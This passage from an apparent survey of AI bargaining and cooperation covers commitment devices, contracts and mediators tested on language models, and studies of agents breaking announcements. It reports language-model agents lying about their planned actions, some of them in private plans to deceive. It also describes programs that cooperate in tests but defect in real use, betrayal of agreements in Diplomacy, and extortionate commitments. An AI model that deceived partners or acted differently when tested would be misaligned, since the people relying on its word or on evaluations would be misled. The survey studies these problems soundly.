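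DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such games. Each player knows its own type, such as strong or weak, and has only a probability for the other's. Let xⱼ(tⱼ) be what player j expects from a deal when its type is tⱼ. Any feasible deal can arise in equilibrium if, for every player j and every type tⱼ,

xⱼ(tⱼ) ≥ max over aⱼ of E[uⱼ(aⱼ, τ) | tⱼ]

where aⱼ is j's action and τ is the harshest punishment that the others can impose without revealing their own types to j. In the example, a strong challenger must get at least 7, a weak one at least 3, and the defender at least 3 on average, which is what it would get if the challenger always fought. The converse also holds, so no other deals can arise. In the equilibrium that they construct, each player's device reveals its type only to players who use the agreed device. It plays its part in the deal if everyone uses that device, and punishes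 anyone who doesn't.

The players' ability to prove their types is essential. In Forges's earlier theorem, from *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013), players can make conditional commitments but can't verify each other's types, so the deal also has to leave nobody with a reason to lie. A weak challenger would claim to be strong to get 7.5 instead of 3.5. Any peaceful deal would therefore have to give both types the same amount, at least 7, leaving the defender with at most 3.

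The theorem rests on strong assumptions. Players can reveal their exact type or nothing, but can't fake a type. They agree on the initial probabilities, share a trustworthy source of random numbers, and submit their commitment devices at the same time. The devices are fully credible and can respond to each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had these abilities, and presented the result as an ideal to aim for.

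They also replaced the exact matching of devices with a version of Oesterheld's program that checks whether the others disclose and cooperate. If it cooperates without checking 1% of the time and no payoff exceeds 10, nobody can gain more than about 0.2 by departing from it. The programs must not have access to their depth in the chain of simulations, because a program that could detect a simulation might cooperate there and defect in the real game.

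### Is this the code that runs?

When agents run on their owners' machines, A can show B a cooperative program and then run a different one. This can't happen in Tennenholtz's model, because the shared computer runs the programs the players submitted. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists code that its owner can modify after inspection among the weaknesses of this approach. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other side sees, the only pure equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the dataset dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

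B could test A's program instead of reading it. This helps only if the program can't distinguish a test from a real exchange, since otherwise it could cooperate in every test and defect in the real exchange.

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest a secure box in which copies of the two agents inspect each other's full code. The copies can report only what each side's commitments require, and the box deletes its contents if either copy tries to send out anything else. This would also help because A's code may contain the information that A wants to disclose only on certain conditions, which ordinary inspection would reveal. Both sides still have to trust the box, and B has to know that the copy of A inside it matches the agent outside. A simpler proposal is to build agents in separate modules, so that A can show the code for its strategy without showing the code that contains its private information.

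Partial verification may be enough for some cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues varied how much information each of their eight programs could get about its opponent. More information generally led to more cooperation, except over a few narrow ranges where the programs had little information to begin with. The results on noisy commitments suggest the same.

### Commitments made in haste

An agent that commits early may get better terms, which gives both sides a reason to hurry. Suppose A and B dispute a prize of 10, have equal chances of winning a war, and would each lose 1 by fighting, so war is worth 4 to each on average. If neither commits, they split the prize and get 5 each. If only A locks in a demand for 5.5, B accepts 4.5 because that is better than fighting. If both lock in 5.5, their demands add up to more than the prize, so they fight and each expects only 4.

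Let q be the chance that B is committing to its demand at the same moment. A expects 5.5 − 1.5q from committing and 5 − 0.5q from waiting, so committing is better if q is below 1/2. In the equilibrium where both agents reason this way, each commits half the time and they go to war a quarter of the time. Neither has private information, and the war happens only because they can commit.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026), by DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, puts this problem at the centre of its theory. The model has two phases, separated by a time T, when each agent first knows which program the other has chosen to bargain with. Before T, each agent can restrict which program it will use, open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and building new abilities. In the second phase, the programs state their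 demands. If the demands are incompatible, each agent does whatever its program specifies for that case, which may be to fight.

Agents in this model don't have to commit to everything at once. A could commit early to a general principle, such as treating both sides alike, and decide on the exact demand once it knows more. It could also add a clause for renegotiation. In the example, suppose each agent's program has a clause to split the prize equally if the demands clash and the other program has the same clause. Both agents can then demand 5.5 and still get 5 each instead of 4. The clause does nothing if only one side has it, or if the agents can't read each other's clauses.

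A could also refuse to look at B's commitment until it has chosen its own program. B gains from committing early only if A sees the commitment and gives way, so B would have less reason to rush. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky because B might do the same, and each could then lock in a high demand without seeing the other's.

Commitments can be incompatible even when no agent is greedy. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and that different agents may implement them in incompatible ways. DiGiovanni and Clifton had raised a similar worry about neural networks, whose commitments may be implicit in millions of numbers. Separately trained agents might not understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated. Programs that judge others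 by their behavior still need some coordination, though less than programs that look for an exact match.

The 2023 theorem shows that an efficient deal can be an equilibrium, but it doesn't explain how the players come to choose matching devices. DiGiovanni's 2026 model doesn't assume that the players reach an equilibrium or commit simultaneously, and it allows their abilities to change over time. It does assume that all commitments are fully credible and no information is private, although he doubts that relaxing this would much change which measures against conflict are most promising. It also leaves out reputation and the choices of human developers. Nobody has yet combined the theorem and the model into a theory that predicts how often AI agents would reach a deal.

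### Extortion

An agent can use the same powers to demand more than it could otherwise get. In the dataset dilemma, A might commit to cooperate 60% of the time if B's program always cooperates, and to defect otherwise. If B gives in, B gets 1.2 and A gets 2.4, which is more than A would get if both always cooperated. If B refuses, B gets 1.

The challenger in the war example could do something similar. Suppose it commits to fight unless it gets 1.9 more than its war payoff. The defender would then keep 3.1 on average by agreeing, compared with an expected 3 from refusing and facing war with both types of challenger. Agreeing is better for the defender and avoids war, but the defender would have had 4 if nobody had been able to commit. DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem permits this deal as well as the one that benefits everyone.

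B's best protection is probably a commitment of its own. If B's program accepts only equal terms and A can see this before it commits, demanding an unequal deal would earn A 1 instead of 2. DiGiovanni gives the example of a program that demands the whole resource if it can prove that the other program would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. Against this program, an agent that would yield to any demand gets nothing, while one that insists on half gets half.

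But firmness can again lead to incompatible demands, because both sides may insist on what they consider a fair share and disagree about what is fair. In the fighting game, A might argue for 6 because it needs the prize more, while B holds out for 5. The folk theorems don't settle which split to choose, since both are equilibria.

### Mistakes and rigid terms

A commitment that responds automatically to defection also responds to accidents. The identity test is the extreme case, because a harmless typing error leads to mutual defection. Tennenholtz set aside programs with faulty syntax by assuming that anyone who submitted one would suffer a large loss, so nobody would. Programs that analyse behaviour tolerate differences in wording but may be less tolerant of faults. If B's program fails to cooperate 5% of the time, no valid proof can show that it will cooperate, so DupocBot defects against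 it every time.

Oesterheld's program can spread an error through the chain of simulations. Suppose that each run of either program, simulated or real, has a 5% chance of failing and producing a defection. If the probability of cooperating is c, then

c = 0.95 × (ε + (1 − ε)c)

With ε at 1%, the cooperation rate c is only about 16%. If a failure occurs in a long chain before the chain ends, everything above the failure turns into defection. Raising ε to 20% shortens the chain and raises c to about 79%, but it also lets a program that always defects earn 1.4 instead of 1.02.

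Programs can also act without being certain. Duclaux and colleagues give DupocBot a threshold, so that it cooperates if it considers its opponent likely enough to cooperate. It then doesn't need to identify the other program exactly, but it loses its protection against exploitation. DiGiovanni's suggestion to keep firm commitments separate from a procedure for renegotiating them might help here too, if the agents can agree on what counts as a mistake. An agent that wanted to defect with little penalty would have a reason to claim that its defection was a mistake.

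### What the terms leave out

Even if perfect enforcement stopped both sides from breaking the agreed terms, one could still betray the other in ways the terms didn't cover. *Conditional Recall* notes that legal contracts are incompletely specified, and a contract written as code can have the same gaps. Suppose the agents' programs commit them to send a clean half of the dataset and define "clean" as passing an automatic check for missing values and duplicates. A could send records that pass the check but are two years out of date. A would have kept to the terms but still betrayed B, who had reason to expect useful data.

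Some gaps may be deliberate. Kalai and colleagues suggest studying partial commitments, which rule out some actions and leave the rest to the players. These would be easier to write than a program that covers every case, but they leave more to argue about, and a computer can apply a term only if someone has already decided what it means. For example, A and B might both commit not to sell the combined dataset, then disagree about whether training a commercial model on it counts as selling it.

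Disclosure creates a longer-lasting gap because the challenger that let in the inspectors can't make the defender forget the weak point they found. If the defender committed only not to attack during the present dispute, it can use that knowledge in the next one without breaking its commitment.

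## Contracts and mediators tested on AI agents

In theory, agents can escape mutual defection by making binding agreements, but they may not choose to do so. Researchers have tested this by offering enforceable agreements to AI agents. In most of these tests, the experimenters' software carries out whatever the agents agree to, so the remaining uncertainty is whether the agents can design a good agreement and will accept it.

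Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, ran a broad comparison with six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning switched on and one without. The models played four games:

- Prisoner's Dilemma: the payoffs are the same as in the dataset dilemma.
- Traveler's Dilemma: two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, both sellers get the lower one, plus 2 for the seller who named it and minus 2 for the other. Each seller wants to undercut the other by 1, which leads both down to 2.
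- Public goods: three players each decide whether to put 1 unit into a common pot. The pot grows by half, and all three share it equally. Each gets 1.5 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does.
- Trust: one player decides whether to invest more money with a second player, who decides whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect.

The prompts gave each model the goal of maximising its own points, and used neutral labels for the actions instead of naming the game. When no agreement was available, the five newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, cooperated about half the time, though much less often in the public goods game.

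### How the mediator and the contract work

Tewolde and colleagues had the models write the agreements themselves. Each model proposed one, each player voted for every proposal it approved of, and the proposal with the most votes won.

In one set of experiments, the proposals were for a mediator, a program that acts for any agent that delegates its decision. The mediator counts how many agents have delegated and plays the same action for all of them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good mediator cooperates if both agents delegate and defects if only one does. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating too and 1 by staying out and defecting. If B stays out, the mediator defects on A's behalf, which is what A would have done anyway. A therefore never does worse by delegating. This would no longer hold if the mediator also cooperated for a lone delegator, because B could then stay out, defect and collect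 3.

A contract in these experiments sets a payment for each action, which the agents pay to one another. It takes effect only if every player signs, and the players then remain free to choose either action. Suppose that the contract makes a defector pay 2 to the other agent:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| A defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

A now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever B does. Any payment above 1 is enough, as with a deposit held by a third party. If both defect, the two payments cancel out. The joint signature is important because payments that each side promises on its own do not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, according to a proof by Jackson and Wilkie that Tewolde and colleagues cite.

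The other two mechanisms, repetition and reputation, don't bind the agents. Under repetition, the same agents kept meeting, with an 80% chance of another round after each one, and saw what everyone had done in the last three rounds. Under reputation, each agent met a new partner every round and saw that partner's recent record. A fuller version also showed the records of the partner's earlier partners.

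Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediators, contracts, repetition and the fuller kind of reputation can all support full cooperation in equilibrium. Mechanisms that depend on further rounds can do so only if those rounds are likely enough. The theorem gives no reason to expect one mechanism to work better than another.

### What the six models did

The mechanisms differed widely in practice. The table shows averages over all pairings of models, or all groups of three in the public goods game. In the first two columns, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

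| | All four games | After selection | Prisoner's Dilemma payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7% | 2% | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% | 1.77 | 1.98 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | not calculated | 1.41 | not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | not calculated | 1.36 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% | 1.83 | 2.00 |
| Contract | 80% | 100% | 1.84 | 2.00 |

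Contracts worked best overall, but their lead depended on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they did no better than mediators and only slightly better than repetition. Their lead over repetition was largest in the public goods game, where contracts achieved 88% of the possible gain and repetition 33%, probably because an agent that stops contributing to punish one free-rider also hurts the third player. In the trust game, repetition did best, with 89% against 78% for contracts. The second player in that game can gain 10 by defecting, so a contract needs a payment above 10 to remove the temptation, and most models often proposed terms that failed.

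One well-designed proposal was usually enough, since the other models could vote for it. However, GPT-4o and Qwen often did not delegate even when a good mediator had won the vote. In some cases GPT-4o worked out that delegating was its best action, then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". Models signed the winning contracts more consistently, which explains much of the contracts' lead over mediators.

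The columns headed "after selection" come from a simulation of users who switch to whichever models earn more. All six models start with equal shares of the population, and over 1,000 steps those that earn more gain share from those that earn less. With no mechanism, this removes what little cooperation there was, but with a mediator or contract it makes cooperation almost universal. GPT-4o's earnings show why. In the plain Prisoner's Dilemma it averaged 0.72, the lowest of the six, because the others exploited its cooperation, so its decline lowers cooperation. With a mediator it was again the lowest, at 1.31, but because it failed to cooperate reliably, so its decline raises cooperation.

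This is encouraging for anyone who worries that competition will favour ruthless agents. However, the simulation only changes the shares of six fixed models. A model trained specifically to profit from these contracts might exploit weaknesses that none of the six did.

Contracts can also make the results less equal, because they move money between agents. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 under contracts, less than the 1 it would have had if nobody had contributed. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than it would have had under full cooperation. The margins of error are wide (0.62 for Claude and 0.29 for Qwen), since each combination of models ran only three times.

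Cooperation between the players isn't always good for everyone else. In the story behind the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers who cooperate both charge 5 instead of 2, so buyers pay more.

### When partners change

Repetition worked much less well when the partners changed each round. The share of the possible gain fell from 59% to 32%, and to 23% when the agents saw the fuller record. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round, but punishment does not fully explain the drop, because they also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record yet. In their written reasoning under reputation, they never cited reciprocity, and they mentioned uncertainty about the other players 58% of the time.

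When Tewolde and colleagues raised the probability of another round from 0.7 to 0.9 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the average payoff under the simpler reputation system fell from 1.54 to 1.32, even though a good reputation should be more valuable when future rounds are more likely. Showing agents fewer past rounds tended to help. The models may handle long histories badly, in which case a clearer summary of each partner's conduct might work better than a full record. Tewolde and colleagues did not test systems with explicit rules for who counts as a good partner.

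An AI agent that cooperates well with a regular partner may not do so when it trades with strangers in an open market, even if everyone's record is public.

### Agents that learn to commit

The language models in *CoopEval* could draw on everything they had read about game theory. For *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, researchers trained agents that started with no strategy and learned by trial and error which choices earned more. The agents played what the researchers call Markov commitment games, in which every round has three steps:

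1. Each agent announces the action it proposes to take.
2. Each agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to them.
3. If everyone commits, the environment carries out the proposed actions. Otherwise each agent acts as it likes.

Agents can make mutual commitments without seeing each other's code. Each agent learns separately what to propose, when to commit and how to act without a deal. When it adjusts its proposals, it also considers how a different proposal would change the other agents' willingness to commit.

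Mutual defection is still an equilibrium of this game, and agents may settle there before they discover anything better. The researchers therefore tested a version of the training that penalises proposals unless, for every agent i,

E[Qᵢ(s, m)] ≥ E[Qᵢ(s, a)]

Here s is the current situation, m is the set of proposed actions, a is the set of actions the agents would take without a deal, and Qᵢ is agent i's expected long-run payoff. A proposal should leave no agent worse off than it would be without a deal. A selfish owner might not want to train an agent to consider the others' payoffs, but the others are unlikely to consent to a proposal that harms them.

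In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time. Without a joint commitment, their cooperation rate fell to zero, so they had not become generous in general. If the other agent proposed to defect, they refused the deal and defected too. They were as willing to accept a deal in which they defected and the other agent cooperated as one in which both cooperated. In a public goods game, agents trained with the penalty agreed on joint proposals more than 99% of the time in groups of two, three, five and ten.

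In a harder game, both agents got 0 if they chose the same action. If they chose differently, one got 2 and the other lost 1. No deal about a single round can benefit both agents, but a deal covering several rounds can. When the researchers let the agents commit to several rounds at once, the agents learned to take turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 a round.

### Earlier contracts

In 2022, Christoffersen, Haupt and colleagues proposed formal contracts that let learning agents agree to binding transfers of reward. The Markov commitment games team reran this method in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and their agents ended up defecting. The team attributed this to the lack of a hand-picked set of possible contracts suited to the game.

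Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Get It Cooperating*, gave agents built on GPT-4 contract terms taken from the earlier work. The form of each contract was fixed, and the agents chose only the size of the payment. Total rewards tripled in the Prisoner's Dilemma and rose by 40% in a public goods game. In one public goods run, though, an agent refused the contracts and contributed nothing, and the others soon copied it.

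Yan and colleagues also tried a game in which agents gather apples that grow back faster when other apples are nearby. An agent under contract had to pay the others if it picked an apple from a sparse area. With contracts, the apples lasted 18 rounds on average instead of 13, and total rewards rose by 33%. When only half the agents could use contracts, the gain was 15%. Agents with contracts earned more than those without, who responded by picking apples more aggressively, even when they knew how the contracts worked.

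These results come from only five or ten runs per condition, but they suggest that simple contracts suited these models best. The agents did worse when they could also choose their partners and how long a contract lasted. The newer models in *CoopEval* handled somewhat more freedom, though they only had to set one number per action.

### Breaking agreements in Diplomacy

Agents can also make agreements that no software enforces. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, studied such agreements in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe and negotiate before each turn. They gave agents that had learned to play without talking two ways to negotiate. A pair of agents could agree either not to attack each other in the next turn or on the exact moves both would make. The agents judged possible deals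 by simulating their consequences.

When agreements were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not. Kramár and colleagues then introduced "deviators", agents that made agreements but could break them. The more sophisticated deviators assumed that their partner would keep the agreement and chose their own best move on that basis. These deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements.

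Kramár and colleagues tested two defences. Some agents simply stopped negotiating with a deviator for the rest of the game, which reduced its advantage. Others, called sanctioning agents, turned against it. They chose moves to maximise

Vᵢ − αVⱼ

where Vᵢ is the agent's own chance of winning, Vⱼ is the deviator's, and α is the weight on harming the deviator. With α set to 1, a sanctioning agent cared as much about lowering the deviator's chance as about raising its own. When most players were sanctioning agents, the deviators won less often than they did.

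Kramár and colleagues also tuned a cleverer deviator to play against six sanctioning agents. It kept its agreements until it had a lot to gain from breaking one and the others had become too weak to punish it. It won only 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents when the agreements were about peace, and 1.0% more often when they were about exact moves. It kept at least 99.7% of its agreements. In the peace version, the games in which it broke one lasted 101 turns on average, and the break came around turn 82. Sanctions thus removed nearly all of the advantage of betrayal, and the betrayals that remained came late, as one would expect in a game that has to end.

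Sanctioning a deviator can also reduce an agent's own chance of winning, because the move that hurts the deviator may not be the agent's best move. An agent might do better by leaving the punishment to others, and if enough agents did so, betrayal would become advantageous again. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues describe a population of sanctioning agents as only close to equilibrium.

### When enforcement is imperfect

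The terms in all these tests are unusually clear. The software can detect whether a player chose the cooperative action. Even the peace agreements in Diplomacy consist of a list of forbidden moves. The dataset agents, by contrast, would need a judge to decide whether each file was clean.

A larger payment can make up for honest errors of judgement. Suppose the judge classifies one file in ten wrongly, in either direction. Defecting then raises A's chance of paying from 10% to 90%, so the contract works if 0.8 times the payment is more than 1, that is, if the payment is above 1.25.

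Enforcement was also free in these experiments. In the dataset dilemma, cooperation is worth 1 more to each agent than mutual defection, so a contract that costs each of them more than 1 to enforce is not worth signing. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, reported that cryptographic proofs could guarantee that a neural network had run as promised, but made even a small model such as GPT-2 run 10 to 20 times slower. A cheaper alternative is to monitor agents and penalise those caught defecting. If the monitor catches only half of all defections, the penalty in the dataset dilemma has to exceed 2 instead of 1. Sun and colleagues warn that this approach fails when a single defection can bring in an enormous sum, and mention a case in which someone exploited this weakness and caused a $20 million loss.

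The enforcer may also cheat. In *CoopEval* the mediator's plan is public and the software follows it exactly. A mediator with interests of its own could cooperate on B's behalf while defecting on A's. A would then get 3 instead of 2, so A could offer a bribe of up to 1 without losing by it. B would at least notice the bad result. Sun and colleagues describe a case that is harder to detect, in which agents rely on a mediator to confirm how their opponents' programs work. A bribed mediator could give a false report, and no single agent would have the evidence to expose it.

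An enforcer can profit from what it knows without taking a bribe. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are 10 and 6, the winner should pay 6, but an auctioneer who has seen both bids can add a fake bid of 9 and collect 9. Agents can also cheat an honest enforcer by giving it false information about what has happened.

Sun and colleagues, most of whom worked for blockchain organisations, recommend spreading the enforcer's job across many computers so that nobody has to trust any single one. Their own examples show that this does not fully solve the problem, because whoever assembles the next block of transactions on a blockchain can see a large purchase coming, buy first and sell at the higher price the purchase creates.

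## Promises that nothing enforces

Agents can still make promises when they have no enforcer or lack the resources to use one. Such promises are cheap talk, and whether the listener has good reason to believe them depends on the game.

The usual test of an unenforced promise is whether the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. In a single round of the dataset dilemma, A's promise to cooperate fails this test, because A still does better by defecting if B believes it. *Words are not Wind* (Krellner and Han, 2025) adds that B should defect even if it believes A.

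A promise can pass the test in the Stag Hunt, a game about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, use these payoffs:

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A hunts hare | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B believes that A will hunt the stag, B will hunt it too, since 5 is better than 3. A then gets 5 by keeping its promise and 3 by breaking it, so it has no reason to break it. B doesn't need to be certain that A will keep its promise. If B thinks the probability is q, it expects 5q from hunting the stag and 1 + 2q from hunting the hare, so the stag is better when q is above 1/3.

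The promise still doesn't prove that A is honest. If A has decided to hunt the hare, perhaps because it doubts B, it gets 3 when B goes after the stag and only 1 when B doesn't. A would therefore like B to believe the promise even when it is false. The message helps by giving both hunters the same expectation, which each then has reason to fulfil, but very suspicious hunters may ignore it. (An apology that costs nothing raises the same doubt.)

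Repetition can turn the dataset dilemma into something like a Stag Hunt. When the chance of another round is 0.9, an agent does better by cooperating with a partner that will cooperate until the agent defects. Against a partner that always defects, the agent expects 10 from defecting too and only 9 from cooperating until the partner defects. A would now want to keep a promise to cooperate for as long as B does.

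### Promises that the models did not choose

Language models may not reason this way. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, a study from April, tested nine of them on promises in six games, each played once in groups of three to five:

- Diner's Dilemma: the diners split the bill equally, and each orders a cheap dish or an expensive one.
- El Farol Bar: each player decides whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if fewer than half of the group go.
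- Fishing: each player takes up to 5 fish from a lake. If the total exceeds 3 per player, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing.
- Volunteer's Dilemma: a volunteer gets 0 and everyone else gets 1, but if nobody volunteers, everyone loses 5.
- Public goods: the rules are the same as in *CoopEval*, except that each player has 5 tokens and chooses how many to contribute.
- Weakest link: each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5, and gets three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice their own.

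The researchers wrote the promises themselves. They told a model what it had announced and what the other players had announced, then asked for its actual choice. They instructed the model to maximise its own outcome and imposed no penalty for breaking a promise.

On average, the models broke 56.6% of these promises, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Many of the breaches did no harm. In one fishing scenario, three players can take up to nine fish in total without the lake collapsing. The model has announced that it will take two, and the others four each, which makes ten. If they all keep their word, they all get nothing. If the model takes one fish instead of two, it keeps that fish and the others keep their catch.

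Shi and colleagues therefore sorted the breaches by who gained from them, on the assumption that the other players kept their promises. The table shows how often the models committed each kind of breach when they had the opportunity:

| Effect of breaking the promise | Share of opportunities taken |
|---|---|
| Helps the model without harming the group | 72.9% |
| Helps the model and harms the group | 38.4% |
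| Helps the group but not the model | 27.7% |
| Helps neither | 19.3% |

The models took harmless gains about twice as often as gains at the group's expense, though the two kinds of opportunity mostly arose in different games. The models also differed sharply from one another. In the public goods game, where any breach that benefits the model also harms the group, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B broke every promise to contribute, while Qwen3-30B kept all of its promises.

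The researchers also had another model, GPT-5.1, read the explanations that accompanied 20,428 breaches. About half never mentioned the announcement. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models broke promises because they pursued payoffs without reflection, not because they set out to deceive. This conclusion is stronger than their counts support, because only three of the nine models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-30B) left the announcement out of most of their explanations. A model that gives a brief explanation may also have little reason to discuss a promise that somebody else wrote for it.

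### Plan, announcement and action

In *When Agents Lie* (July 2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues let the models write their own announcements and play the same six games for ten rounds. Each group had five agents, all running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action after reading any earlier announcements, and then chose its real action. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated the others' trustworthiness from 1 to 5. It could read its own ratings when it made its next plan.

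The table shows how often the agents' actions differed from their announcements:

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Fishing | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public goods | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest link | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

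The range from 0% to 98.6% covers two models, but each model also varied widely from game to game. A developer who tested Llama only on the fishing game would think it fairly reliable.

In the three cases with the highest rates, nearly all of the breaches followed a private plan in which the agent wrote that it would announce one action and take the other, but only 4.5% of GPT's breaches in the Volunteer's Dilemma followed such a plan. The models wrote these plans on request, so the plans may not reveal how a model reached its decision. The prompt also asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

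A high rate of broken announcements doesn't necessarily mean that the agents exploited each other. In the Diner's Dilemma, an expensive dish is worth 10 to the diner and adds 8 to the bill, while a cheap dish is worth 5 and adds 2. When five diners split the bill evenly, switching from cheap to expensive gives the diner 5 more in enjoyment and costs each person 1.2. Everyone is therefore tempted to switch, although they get 3 each if all order cheap and only 2 each if all order expensive.

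GPT agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2. Llama agents also broke almost every announcement, but they announced the expensive dish and then cooperated by ordering the cheap one, earning 2.99. Their trust ratings stayed close to the minimum, averaging 1.07, even though each agent benefited when the others ordered the cheap dish.

The same habit was wasteful in the bar game, where Llama agents announced that they would go and then stayed at home. Judging by their payoffs, a Llama agent went only once in 200 rounds, although two of the five could have gone every round and earned 10 each.

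Agents could also become more honest without cooperating more. All the Claude agents broke their announcements in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, but only 6% did so in the second, because they had mostly stopped announcing the cheap dish. They kept ordering the expensive one and earning 2. In the public goods game, GPT's rate of broken announcements fell from 97% to 5% while its payoff stayed close to 5, which is what players get if nobody contributes. Only Claude became both more honest and more cooperative in that game. Its rate of broken announcements fell from 100% to 8%, and its payoff rose from 5 to 6.07, out of a possible 7.5.

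### Mixed groups

Llama agents did well in the Diner's Dilemma when they played only with each other. When Shi and colleagues put one Llama agent with four GPT agents, the Llama agent scored an average of 0.82 a round and the GPT agents averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, the Llama agent averaged 0.02 and the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten.

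The diners split the bill equally, so anyone who orders the expensive dish finishes the round exactly 5 ahead of anyone who orders the cheap one. The averages therefore imply that the GPT and Claude agents ordered the expensive dish almost every time, while the Llama agent ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude.

Shi and colleagues attribute the gaps to how the models interpret announcements. They argue that Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and adjusts its own action to it, while GPT and Claude treat it as non-binding. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after reading everyone else's announcement, with a gap of 2.45 among GPT agents and 2.77 among Claude agents. This fits the explanation, because seeing more announcements helps an agent only if it interprets them correctly.

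Other results fit less well with the explanation that Llama followed announcements and Claude ignored them. Llama matched Claude's announcements 55% of the time when it announced first, while the Claude agents matched Llama's 80% of the time. The gap also reversed when two Llama agents played with three GPT agents. Llama then averaged 4.38, which was 2.85 more than GPT. The mix of models clearly affects who gains, but the reason is less certain.

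The damage also depended on the game. In the public goods game, no gap was larger than 0.45. In the bar game, a lone Claude agent that announced first averaged 7.40, while the four Llama agents averaged 0.04. The Claude agent did not harm them directly, because they stayed at home as usual and left the bar free.

### Steadier is not the same as more honest

In September, Lorè and colleagues tested whether messages make an agent's behaviour steadier from one round to the next. They used four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5, Granite 3.3, Gemma 2 and Falcon 3. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt or one of two other games, without knowing how many rounds there would be. The prompts presented each game in six ways, for example as a business decision or a matter of international relations. Half the pairs could exchange one-sentence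 messages before each round, and neither agent saw the other's message until both had written one.

The agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. An agent that chose independently each round with fixed odds would switch at most half the time on average, so many of the agents without messages were alternating. Qwen switched 94.4% of the time and Granite 91.7%. Both did this even in Harmony, a game where cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Lorè and colleagues note that a simple tendency not to repeat the last answer would produce this pattern.

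Qwen and Granite account for most of the improvement. Their switching fell by 83.2 and 73.5 percentage points, compared with 14.5 for Gemma and 8.3 for Falcon. Messages clearly reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and presentation, and increased it in five, all of which involved a social or team setting.

Messages also raised the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game, and raised average payoffs by 0.4 to 1.0 per round. But the switching rate compares each action only with the agent's previous action, not with what the agent said. An agent that promises to cooperate in all ten rounds but always defects has a switching rate of zero, while one that alternates and truthfully announces each change has a rate of 100%.

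It also isn't clear how much of the effect came from the content of the messages. The researchers took completed games, changed only the latest message, and recalculated how likely the agent was to choose each action. For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 points compared with no message, and an unrelated sentence reduced it by 7.4. For Falcon, unrelated text worked about as well as the real message. For Gemma and Granite, the latest message alone made almost no difference, so their improvement probably depended on earlier messages or on writing their own messages.

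But a message's effect on the models depended on the partner's last move. Lorè and colleagues compared a self-interested message with one about mutual benefit. In Gemma, the self-interested message raised expected switching by 12 points if the partner had just cooperated and lowered it by 24 points if the partner had just defected.

### Comparing the results

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because each study compared a model's action with something different. In April, Shi and colleagues used a promise they had assigned to the model. In July, they used an announcement the model had written. Lorè and colleagues used the model's action in the previous round.

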